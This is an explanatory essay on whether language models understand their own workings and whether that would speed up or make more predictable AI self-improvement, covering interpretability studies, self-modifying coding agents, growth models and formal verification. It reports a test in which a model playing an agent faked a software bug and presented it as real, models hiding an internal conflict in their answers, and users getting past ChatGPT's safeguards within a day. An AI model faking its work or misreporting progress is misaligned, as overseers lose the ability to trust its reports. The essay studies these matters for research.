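In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features represent, which words in a prompt had influenced an answer, and how replacing certain activations would affect the answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Song's argument applies here too, since a model is bound to be better at reading its own activations than another model's. But it makes little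 difference to someone who wants good explanations whether the advantage comes from special access or from similarity.

Li and colleagues used the output of existing interpretability tools as the correct answers in training. A model trained this way learns to predict what the tools would find. If a tool is wrong about a feature, as sparse autoencoders sometimes are, the model will learn to repeat the mistake.

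Avichal Goel and colleagues trained models to describe changes to their own weights. They made many small modifications with known effects, such as a hidden behaviour or a new piece of knowledge. They then trained an add-on that, when attached to a modified model, makes it describe how it has changed. The add-on worked on modifications it hadn't been trained on, though these were of the same two general types. This experiment comes closest of all these to self-knowledge about weights. But the model describes what a change does, and only after somebody else has made it.

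Barez and colleagues now treat models that interpret themselves as a distinct research direction, and they separately discuss how to validate what the models report.

### What a model can put into words

All these experiments start from a question and check the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead started from a model's internal representations and asked which of them the model can talk about.

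Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 passages. Averaging picks out a general readiness to produce a word such as "spider", whatever the passage is about. This gave one direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for. It is named after the Jacobian, the table of effects they calculated.

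In the layers where it carries meaningful content, the J-space typically holds about 25 active directions at once and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of what the model represents at any moment therefore lies outside the part it can readily report. But variation in the activations doesn't measure how much computation they carry, so we can't conclude that a model knows a tenth of what it is doing.

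By itself, a link between the J-space and speech would be unsurprising, since the researchers defined the directions by their effect on words. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept can also produce a report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", they swapped its representation of soccer for one of rugby, and it answered "Rugby". They then extracted representations of many concepts by a method that doesn't involve the J-space, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the parts separately at equal strength:

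| What they swapped | Share of the representation's variation | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| the part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| the part outside it | about 93% | 5% |

The part outside the J-space had a small effect, which vanished when the researchers also prevented that part from influencing the J-space. Nearly everything the model could report about its choice depended on a small fraction of what it represented.

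The same fraction takes part in reasoning that the model never writes down. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represented "spider" internally and answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, random swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. A larger model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, and 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its J-space in that order.

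Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The processing that keeps its Spanish grammatical therefore doesn't depend on the activity that lets it name the language.

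An experiment with line lengths shows the same separation more clearly. Given text with short lines, the model kept breaking its own lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in its J-space. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and it answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties there changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. So the model could retrieve the length when asked, but the mechanism that breaks the lines did not depend on this reportable version.

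A model may also omit something it could report. Gurnee and colleagues forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin an answer with an option it had earlier rejected, for instance on whether to put animal welfare ahead of cheap food. The word "BUT" became prominent in its J-space. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option, so someone who read only its answers would have missed the conflict.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, so the true reportable part, which Gurnee and colleagues say they capture only approximately, may be larger than the J-space. The content of the J-space also isn't especially about the model. When the researchers suppressed it, the model's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person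 opening an unexpected letter. Anthropic's researchers ran both this study and Lindsey's on the company's own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect, though people have since applied the method to open models.

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey during the work, and that it changed partly in response. They helped develop the theory of the brain from which the study takes the term "workspace".

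### Reporting a state and knowing a mechanism

Suppose a model sometimes gives 85 as the sum of 36 and 59. In the school method, a familiar mistake is forgetting to carry the 1, which gives 85. If the model relied on its own account of using this method, it would try to strengthen the carrying step, but it has no such step. The error could instead come from the estimating path. If the estimate is 82 instead of 92, the sum seems to lie between 78 and 86, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 85. In that case, the estimating path is what needs repair.

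To make that repair on purpose, an engineer would need to know which components produce the estimate, what procedure they follow, and what else relies on them. Models' reports include none of this. When Opus 4.1 correctly detected "bread", it named the content of a state, but the researchers had chosen the layer and the strength after trying many of each. Such a report is useful for the same reason a warning light is, but an engineer would still have to find the source of the problem.

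Gurnee and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind such reports. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy J-space content from one position in the text to another. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off equal numbers of random heads did not lower it. The model had used these heads to make its reports without needing any knowledge of them. An engineer who wanted to improve the model's introspection could start with them.

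By the grades Yudkowsky proposed in 2002, concept injection shows a sensory tie, since the model's report reflects what is happening inside it. Self-prediction and the experiment with random preferences show a predictive tie, though mostly to behaviour. Li and colleagues found a limited predictive tie to internal changes, because their models learned to predict the effect of replacing some activations. A manipulative tie would require a model to start with a desired result and work out which change to its own network would produce it. None of these experiments tested that ability. Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra edited weights, but even if this is confirmed, the weights belonged to other networks.

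One could test whether a model understands its own workings by asking it which of several edits to a copy of itself would fix a particular fault, and then making the edits. A different model of similar ability would be given the same task and the same information. If the two did equally well, the first model would understand itself no better than an outsider does.

Some deliberate changes may not require such knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if silent thinking uses the same representations as speech, then training what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks and asked it to reflect on what it was doing. The model wrote these reflections with access to some of Anthropic's written principles, and the researchers then trained it to produce them without the principles. They later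 tested the model, without asking it to reflect, in the role of an agent that had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (full admission) to 1 (presenting the fake as real). When the researchers suppressed 176 words related to ethics and reflection in the trained model's J-space, the score rose to 0.22.

Here the model supplied the content of an improvement to itself in ordinary language, and gradient descent determined which weights to change. People had the idea and measured the effect, but neither they nor the model had to know what any single weight was for. The method can only change behaviour that depends on what the model can put into words, so it would probably do little to improve how the model breaks its lines or estimates a sum.

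To learn about mechanisms of that kind, a model would have to study itself from outside, as researchers do. It could run circuit tracing or a sparse autoencoder on a copy of its own weights and interpret the results as it would for any other network. Its findings would then be subject to the limits of those tools. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that it might interpret its own features somewhat better than another model would, so it could be a useful assistant in this work.

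## Would self-understanding make self-improvement faster?

Present language models know little about the mechanisms in their own weights. If an AI has to understand itself before it can improve itself, that ignorance ought to hold it back. A reader of *AI safety in the age of neural networks*, an online essay from 2016, reduced this idea to a few lines in the comments. Written out in full, the argument is:

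1. If programmers can't understand a system, the system can't understand itself.
2. A system that doesn't understand itself can't redesign itself on purpose.
3. An opaque AI will therefore improve itself slowly.

The essay argues that an AI that could read its own weights still wouldn't know which ones to change, because a network doesn't hold its knowledge in an explicit form. The AI could instead train a new network as its "child", but training takes far more computing power than running a finished network, needs huge amounts of data, and may fail. The essay predicted one or two decades of gradual progress, mostly from the exchange of data among many systems, before a single AI could race ahead.

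Another commenter doubted that networks would stay opaque. They expected networks to become generally intelligent only after people added symbolic structure, which would also make the important parts readable. Language models have since become far more capable but are still mostly unreadable, so the argument from opacity still applies to them.

The claim that an AI is as opaque to itself as to its programmers is roughly true today but may not stay true. An AI could run many copies of itself and spend far longer on the problem than its programmers can. The claim that nobody can redesign a system without understanding it matters more.

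### An AI that rewrites its own code

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to avoid the problem, because people would design it and it could read the design. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* compares design with evolution, which keeps a change only if it is useful at once and so can't plan parts that are useful only together. If the genes for a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in a fifth of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A designer who knows what the parts are for can add all five in one step. Yudkowsky thought that even a primitive general intelligence would be a tool for building a better one.

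In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that this could lead to a "fast" rise in ability, by which he meant weeks or hours rather than years. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting the gains to stay inside one system, because an AI can change its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. It would therefore keep the "compound interest" on its improvements.

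Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he named the American engineer Douglas Engelbart as the person who came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

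Yudkowsky thought the decisive factor was how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In the terms of his 2002 paper, Engelbart's team was only weakly self-improving, because it improved its tools but not its engineers' brains.

Since then, AI has progressed more as Hanson expected, through shared designs and growing computing power. The computation used to train networks doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. But people did nearly all the research in those years, so this progress is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve if it did the research itself.

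Recursive improvement may not need an AI that rewrites itself. A report from the University of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute describes how separate AI services could automate the tasks that make up AI research. AI as a whole would then speed up its own progress, even though no single system studied or changed itself.

The 2021 essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* draws the opposite conclusion from opacity. It predicts that networks will learn to reorganize their own architecture and learning rules, and it treats reading papers and discussing research as an unnecessary burden. If this is right, explicit understanding would only slow an AI down. As far as is publicly known, however, people and AI systems still improve the leading models mainly by writing ordinary code.

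### Improvement without reading the weights

The researcher Stuart Armstrong has questioned whether a self-improving AI needs access to all of its own code. According to *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, a page on AISafety.info, he argues that an AI could create other agents to work for it, or modify only part of itself. The page adds that an AI could rewrite the code that defines a network's architecture or collects its training data, without editing any weights directly.

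*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists more of these routes, including better training methods, prompts and scaffolds. The gains can be large. The paper cites OpenAI research showing that better software cut the computing power needed to run an image classifier of a given accuracy by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself while its weights stay fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it as a coding agent that edits its own Python scaffold. It starts with one simple agent, which uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has tools for running commands and editing files. It then goes through 80 rounds:

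1. The system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run with other language models.

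| Test | Model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvements were ordinary, and any programmer could read them. For example, the agent became able to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. In a comparison where the original agent wrote all the modifications, progress soon levelled off, so it evidently helped that the agents became better at modifying themselves. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a substantial amount in language model fees.

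The agent could read all of its scaffold, but it couldn't reliably tell which changes would help. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that did worse than their parents. Zhang and colleagues point out that the value of a new tool depends on how the model was trained, since a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. The agent understood the code but not the weights that determined the code's effect, and it made up for this by testing its changes.

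AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, searches for better algorithms by the same kind of trial and selection. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AlphaEvolve sped up by 23% a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on the chips. Since AlphaEvolve itself relies on Gemini models, AI improved the process that produces its successors without anyone interpreting the models' weights.

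But a faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the training. If the kernel took a twentieth of the training time, a 23% speed-up would shorten the whole run by about 1%. AlphaEvolve also discovered a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, only about 2% fewer than the 49 required by the best method previously known.

The same approach can also slow down or stall when an agent tests its changes against a fixed benchmark, because the agent eventually learns everything the benchmark can measure, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Cambridge researchers have proposed a method that avoids this limit. Other projects change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole branches of the family tree are. The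 Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its rules for choosing parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The writer Ted Chiang compares self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A compiler that produces faster programs can translate its own source code to become faster. Repeating this gains little, because the compiler has already applied all its methods for speeding up code. A self-improving AI avoids this limit only if its improvements help it find new methods.

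These systems show that an opaque AI can, at least partly, redesign itself on purpose. It can set a goal, change something it does understand, and measure what happens. Without a model of its weights, it has to make more measurements. How much this slows it down depends on how much time and compute the measurements take.

### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the models are running the largest experiment in AI-assisted AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 to 2025 the company's employees used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their files. From 2025 agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files. According to Anthropic's figures, which Huang summarizes in a newsletter, Claude's share of the code added to the company's projects rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

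*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives other figures of this kind. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less.

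Spending has risen just as steeply. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing daily spending on AI per researcher rising from about $50 in April 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses the jump began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better results, and spending shows only how much people use a tool. Even a large speed-up in programming may speed up research only modestly. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher finishes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. If programming became instantaneous, the researcher would finish twice as fast.

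Direct estimates of productivity vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, gave estimates from 1.4 to 2 times. Both rely on people's assessments of their own work, which can be wrong. A 2025 study found that AI at the time made programmers less productive.

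People also still do the parts of the work that depend most on judgement. Zitong Yang wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI when Der Spiegel (2026) interviewed him. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

### Self-understanding in a growth model

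Economists have a simple model of innovation that helps to show what self-understanding could change. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power. Let R stand for research effort. The model says that

improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

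Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = R^λ × A^(−β)

λ measures how much extra research helps. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually produces less than twice the results. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If research effort stays the same, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 0.71 when β = 0.5 and by 0.59 when β = 0.75.

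Now let AI do all the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, R is proportional to A, and

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

The whole result depends on whether λ is larger than β. The values in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | × 1.07 | × 0.90 |
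| Time for the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | 6.4 months | 2.5 years |

With β = 0.5, progress keeps accelerating, and A would become infinite after about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as growth in which ability reaches infinity in a finite time. No real system can reach infinite ability, so something the model leaves out would have to slow progress first. With β = 0.75, AI continues to improve itself, but more and more slowly. Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good assumed in 1965.

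Self-understanding can enter the model as a multiplier, u, for how much progress each unit of research effort yields:

growth rate ∝ u × A^(λ−β)

A single advance in self-understanding that doubled u would halve all the times in the table, so the first doubling would take six months instead of a year. But progress would still speed up in one column and slow down in the other, because the exponent would be the same.

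Self-understanding would have to keep growing along with the software to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. With β = 0.75, u would need to rise by more than 11% each time A doubled. If instead each generation of AI were harder to understand than the last, so that u fell by more than 7% with each doubling, progress would slow down even in the system with β = 0.5. The argument from opacity is more plausible in this form, because it only requires research to become less productive as AI becomes harder to read. It doesn't require an opaque AI to be unable to redesign itself.

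In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher overall productivity speeds up everything, including the forces that slow progress. Rapid growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI is driving its own acceleration.

### Is progress accelerating by itself yet?

If AI did all the research and R were proportional to A, progress would accelerate when the ratio λ/β was above 1. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort gives an estimate of this ratio. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to be roughly tripling each year, which puts the ratio at almost exactly 1, on the boundary between the two columns. Eth and Davidson, using earlier data from several areas of computing, think software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1.

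But research effort still rises less than in proportion to A, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

They compare this with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, the gain was about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Since the fourfold figure is probably too high, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not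 yet accelerating by itself.

This conclusion depends on an average over a period of rapid change. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They stress that their estimate is very rough and that they have the least evidence about AI's effect on research.

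Other limits could hold progress back even if research became much more productive. Some new algorithms show their advantage only in very large training runs, so researchers may need ever more chips to benefit from them. A fixed supply of chips also limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. Eth and Davidson examine these last two obstacles and think more efficient software could shorten both the experiments and the training enough for acceleration to remain possible.

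Progress may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use one unit of computing. If AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls from two units to about one. Efficiency roughly doubles, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other process. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making code run faster, and less with work that takes many, such as designing new architectures.

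### Analysis instead of experiments

Self-understanding could be most valuable where testing ideas is expensive. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for changing a model's architecture, five of which work, and each idea costs $1 million to test. Testing them all would cost $20 million per success. Researchers who understood the model well enough to rule out 80 of the bad ideas in advance would spend $4 million per success. If each test cost one dollar, the same understanding would save $80 in total, and it would be cheaper to test every idea than to develop that understanding.

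Yudkowsky's example of the eye is an extreme case of the same difference. A change that works only when all five of its parts are right can take thousands of blind attempts to find, because getting four right produces no better result than getting none right. Testing every attempt is practical for a kernel, which runs in a fraction of a second, but not for a change that requires weeks of training.

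Analysis could replace a lot of computationally intensive testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a model for the public. Researchers would still need some of those experiments to gain understanding in the first place. But if analysis could replace half of the experiments, the laboratory could use the same chips to test twice as many of the ideas that still need testing.

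There is some evidence that understanding a training method helps people improve it. A commenter on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* claimed to have improved three published methods within a few months, in each case because the inventors hadn't fully understood why their method worked. One of the methods calculates two gradients for each weight update but uses only the second. The commenter saw that the first also contained useful information and found a way to use both with almost no extra computation. Other researchers had independently published much the same improvement.

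Another participant in that discussion spent days trying to find out why a network was less accurate than expected. The cause was a bug in the code that multiplied matrices. Gradient descent had adjusted the weights to work around the bug, so the network still worked, but less accurately. Faults like this are easy to miss with tests alone, because a mediocre score doesn't show that a better one is possible. Someone who understands what the code should do can find the fault directly.

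These are only anecdotes, and they concern training code, which people could already read. It is harder to find cases in which knowledge of a trained network's internal workings made AI more capable. In an early case from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University made pictures of the features that each layer of the image classifier AlexNet responded to. The pictures revealed flaws in the first layers, which the researchers fixed by having the network process smaller patches of the image at closer intervals. The new version classified images more accurately.

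A later example involves language models. Interpretability researchers had found attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by attending to its previous occurrence. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested an alternative to the transformer for this ability and found that existing versions did badly. They redesigned it to do better on such tests, and the new version also came much closer to transformers at predicting ordinary text.

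In both cases, people learned something about a trained network, used it to change the readable design, and then trained a new network from scratch. They did this without knowing what every weight did, which suggests that partial understanding can guide research. But they still had to test their designs by experiment, and neither project shows how much time the insight saved.

Editing weights directly would save more, because it could avoid retraining altogether. Takehi and colleagues report such edits to GPT-6 Astra, which would be the best evidence so far if other researchers confirmed that understanding had guided the edits. The training method that came out of Anthropic's work on the J-space made a model more honest rather than more capable. There is still little public evidence that interpretability has sped up the development of leading models.

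This could change if AI takes over interpretation. Explaining circuits by hand, as Gao and colleagues did, is too slow to replace many experiments. An AI that did the same work in seconds could check a proposed change against its knowledge of the network before anyone ran a test. Better AI would then be better at reading networks, so u would rise with A, which the growth model requires for self-understanding to have a lasting effect on acceleration.

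Building AI to be readable from the start would currently take far more computing power. Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as comparable opaque models, which is equal to roughly four to six years of progress if software efficiency triples every year. A readable AI would have to improve itself much faster than opaque ones just to catch up.

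## Would self-understanding make self-improvement more predictable?

Even if a readable AI improved more slowly than opaque ones, people might prefer it because they could foresee how it would change. A laboratory about to let an AI redesign itself would want to know whether the new version will keep the goals its makers intended, what it will be able to do, and when it will be ready. Knowing how the AI works helps more with some of these questions than with others.

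### Testing and inspection

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, set out the usual case for readable systems in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Engineers can test any system by giving it inputs and watching the outputs, even if they don't know what happens inside. If they can also read the system, they can use further checks, up to a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. These checks can find faults in rare situations that tests tend to miss.

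One of his examples is a fault in Intel's Pentium processor that cost the company about $500 million in the 1990s. The chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of revealing it. The cause was a few missing entries in a table inside the chip, which anyone could have found by comparing the table with its formula.

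Tests also provide little evidence about conditions that the testers didn't try. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a failure. It probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the same test. The result also becomes unreliable if other drivers grow more aggressive around such cars. A self-improving system changes after every test, so the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

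Nate Soares argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that trial and error is acceptable for ordinary machine learning but not for an AI smarter than people, because its makers need to be confident before the first trial. His example came from *The Evolved Radio* (2002), in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to connect ten transistors into a circuit meant to oscillate 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to time an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell deliberately left capacitors out. Soares mistakenly attributed their absence to the search.

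Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Because oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, the scoring also rewarded any strong signal, even noise, to give the search something to build on. Some circuits earned high scores without oscillating stably. They apparently used metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to pass for the right output.

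Some of the working oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Soares concluded that tests in a simulation would have missed the problem, since nobody would have thought to simulate radio waves. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it also shows a limit of inspection. Someone who had a complete wiring diagram but knew nothing about the room could not have told that the circuit was a radio. Bird and Layzell couldn't fully explain even the successful oscillators, which failed to oscillate when simulated. But moving the board to another room would have been a simple and revealing test.

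Bird and Layzell noted that they could have made the circuits more transparent by restricting the search, but they would have lost unconventional designs. Muehlhauser worried about whether readable designs stay readable as they grow. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a statistical one with 200 parts, but he was unsure whether this would still hold with 100,000 of each.

### What a proof covers

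Suppose someone asks for a program that always returns a list in ascending order and receives this:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

Suppose someone requests a program that returns a list in sorted order, and the program they get always returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so one can prove that the program meets the request for every possible input. The proof is correct, but the specification was wrong because it should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

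Repairing a specification for sorting is easy, but writing one for "never give harmful advice" is much harder, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the effects of advice depend on facts about the user. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI optimizes for it. Language models can translate plain requirements into formal ones, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations usually have the right form but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation may only make people overconfident.

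A proof about a program also relies on assumptions about everything outside the program. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

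*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the same distinction for chips. A proof can show whether a design meets its formal description, but the proof is useful only to the extent that the description matches the manufactured chip.

Some researchers have looked for more general limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the measure from Legg's theorems to study what a formal system can certify about an AI's compliance with a policy. Löb's theorem also limits how far an AI can vouch for a successor by proof. But limits on general methods do not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is quite predictable, even though no procedure can judge every program.

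For a self-improving AI, the most valuable proof would be that its goals stay the same. If the goal were a readable line of code, one could compare the old and new versions and confirm that the line hadn't changed. Soares's thought experiment about an AI that makes diamonds shows why this isn't enough. Its goal might be:

`maximize(number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms)`

Suppose the AI learns more physics and replaces its model of the world with one that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. The line stays the same, but nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon atom". The AI might count zero diamonds everywhere, or count the wrong thing. To keep its goal, it has to know what the old label referred to and find the matching arrangement of particles in the new model. Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how to program this, even with unlimited computing power.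 Self-understanding would help directly here, because the AI would know which parts of itself gave the goal its meaning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way to get strong guarantees without reading the AI itself. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what the AI's actions would cause
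- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model

In one version, the AI submits each plan to the verifier, and only plans that pass can affect the world. The AI and the proof can both stay opaque, because a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, and people need to understand only those lines. But they also have to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to read that too.

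In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, said that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. He added that a proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers would be irrelevant, because computers round. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. These are strong objections to verifying a network, but they don't apply to a verifier that checks only the network's plans. He objected to relying on a world model for that, because somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world.

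One of the proposal's authors answered both him and Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The reply is that a world model can be correct without being exact. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its world model says only that the road's grip, μ, is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The braking distance is

d = v² / (2 × μ × 9.81)

which comes to about 25 metres with the best grip and 51 metres with the worst. The verifier can therefore guarantee that the car will stop within 51 metres of braking, although nobody knows the actual grip. If the road is icy and μ is 0.1, the car needs 204 metres and the guarantee is worthless. The reply recommends a monitor that notices when observations don't fit the model and hands control to a more cautious backup system. That works if the monitor detects the ice before the car has to brake.

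Errors in the world model also add up over time, as do an AI's small doubts about each new successor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

The main dispute is over how much of the world such a model would have to cover. Dickson thinks that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating the human body. In 2022 researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a person has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter replied that the proposal had asked for something narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This is far more practical because it requires comparing sequences rather than simulating bodies, but it would not stop someone from making an unlisted pathogen.

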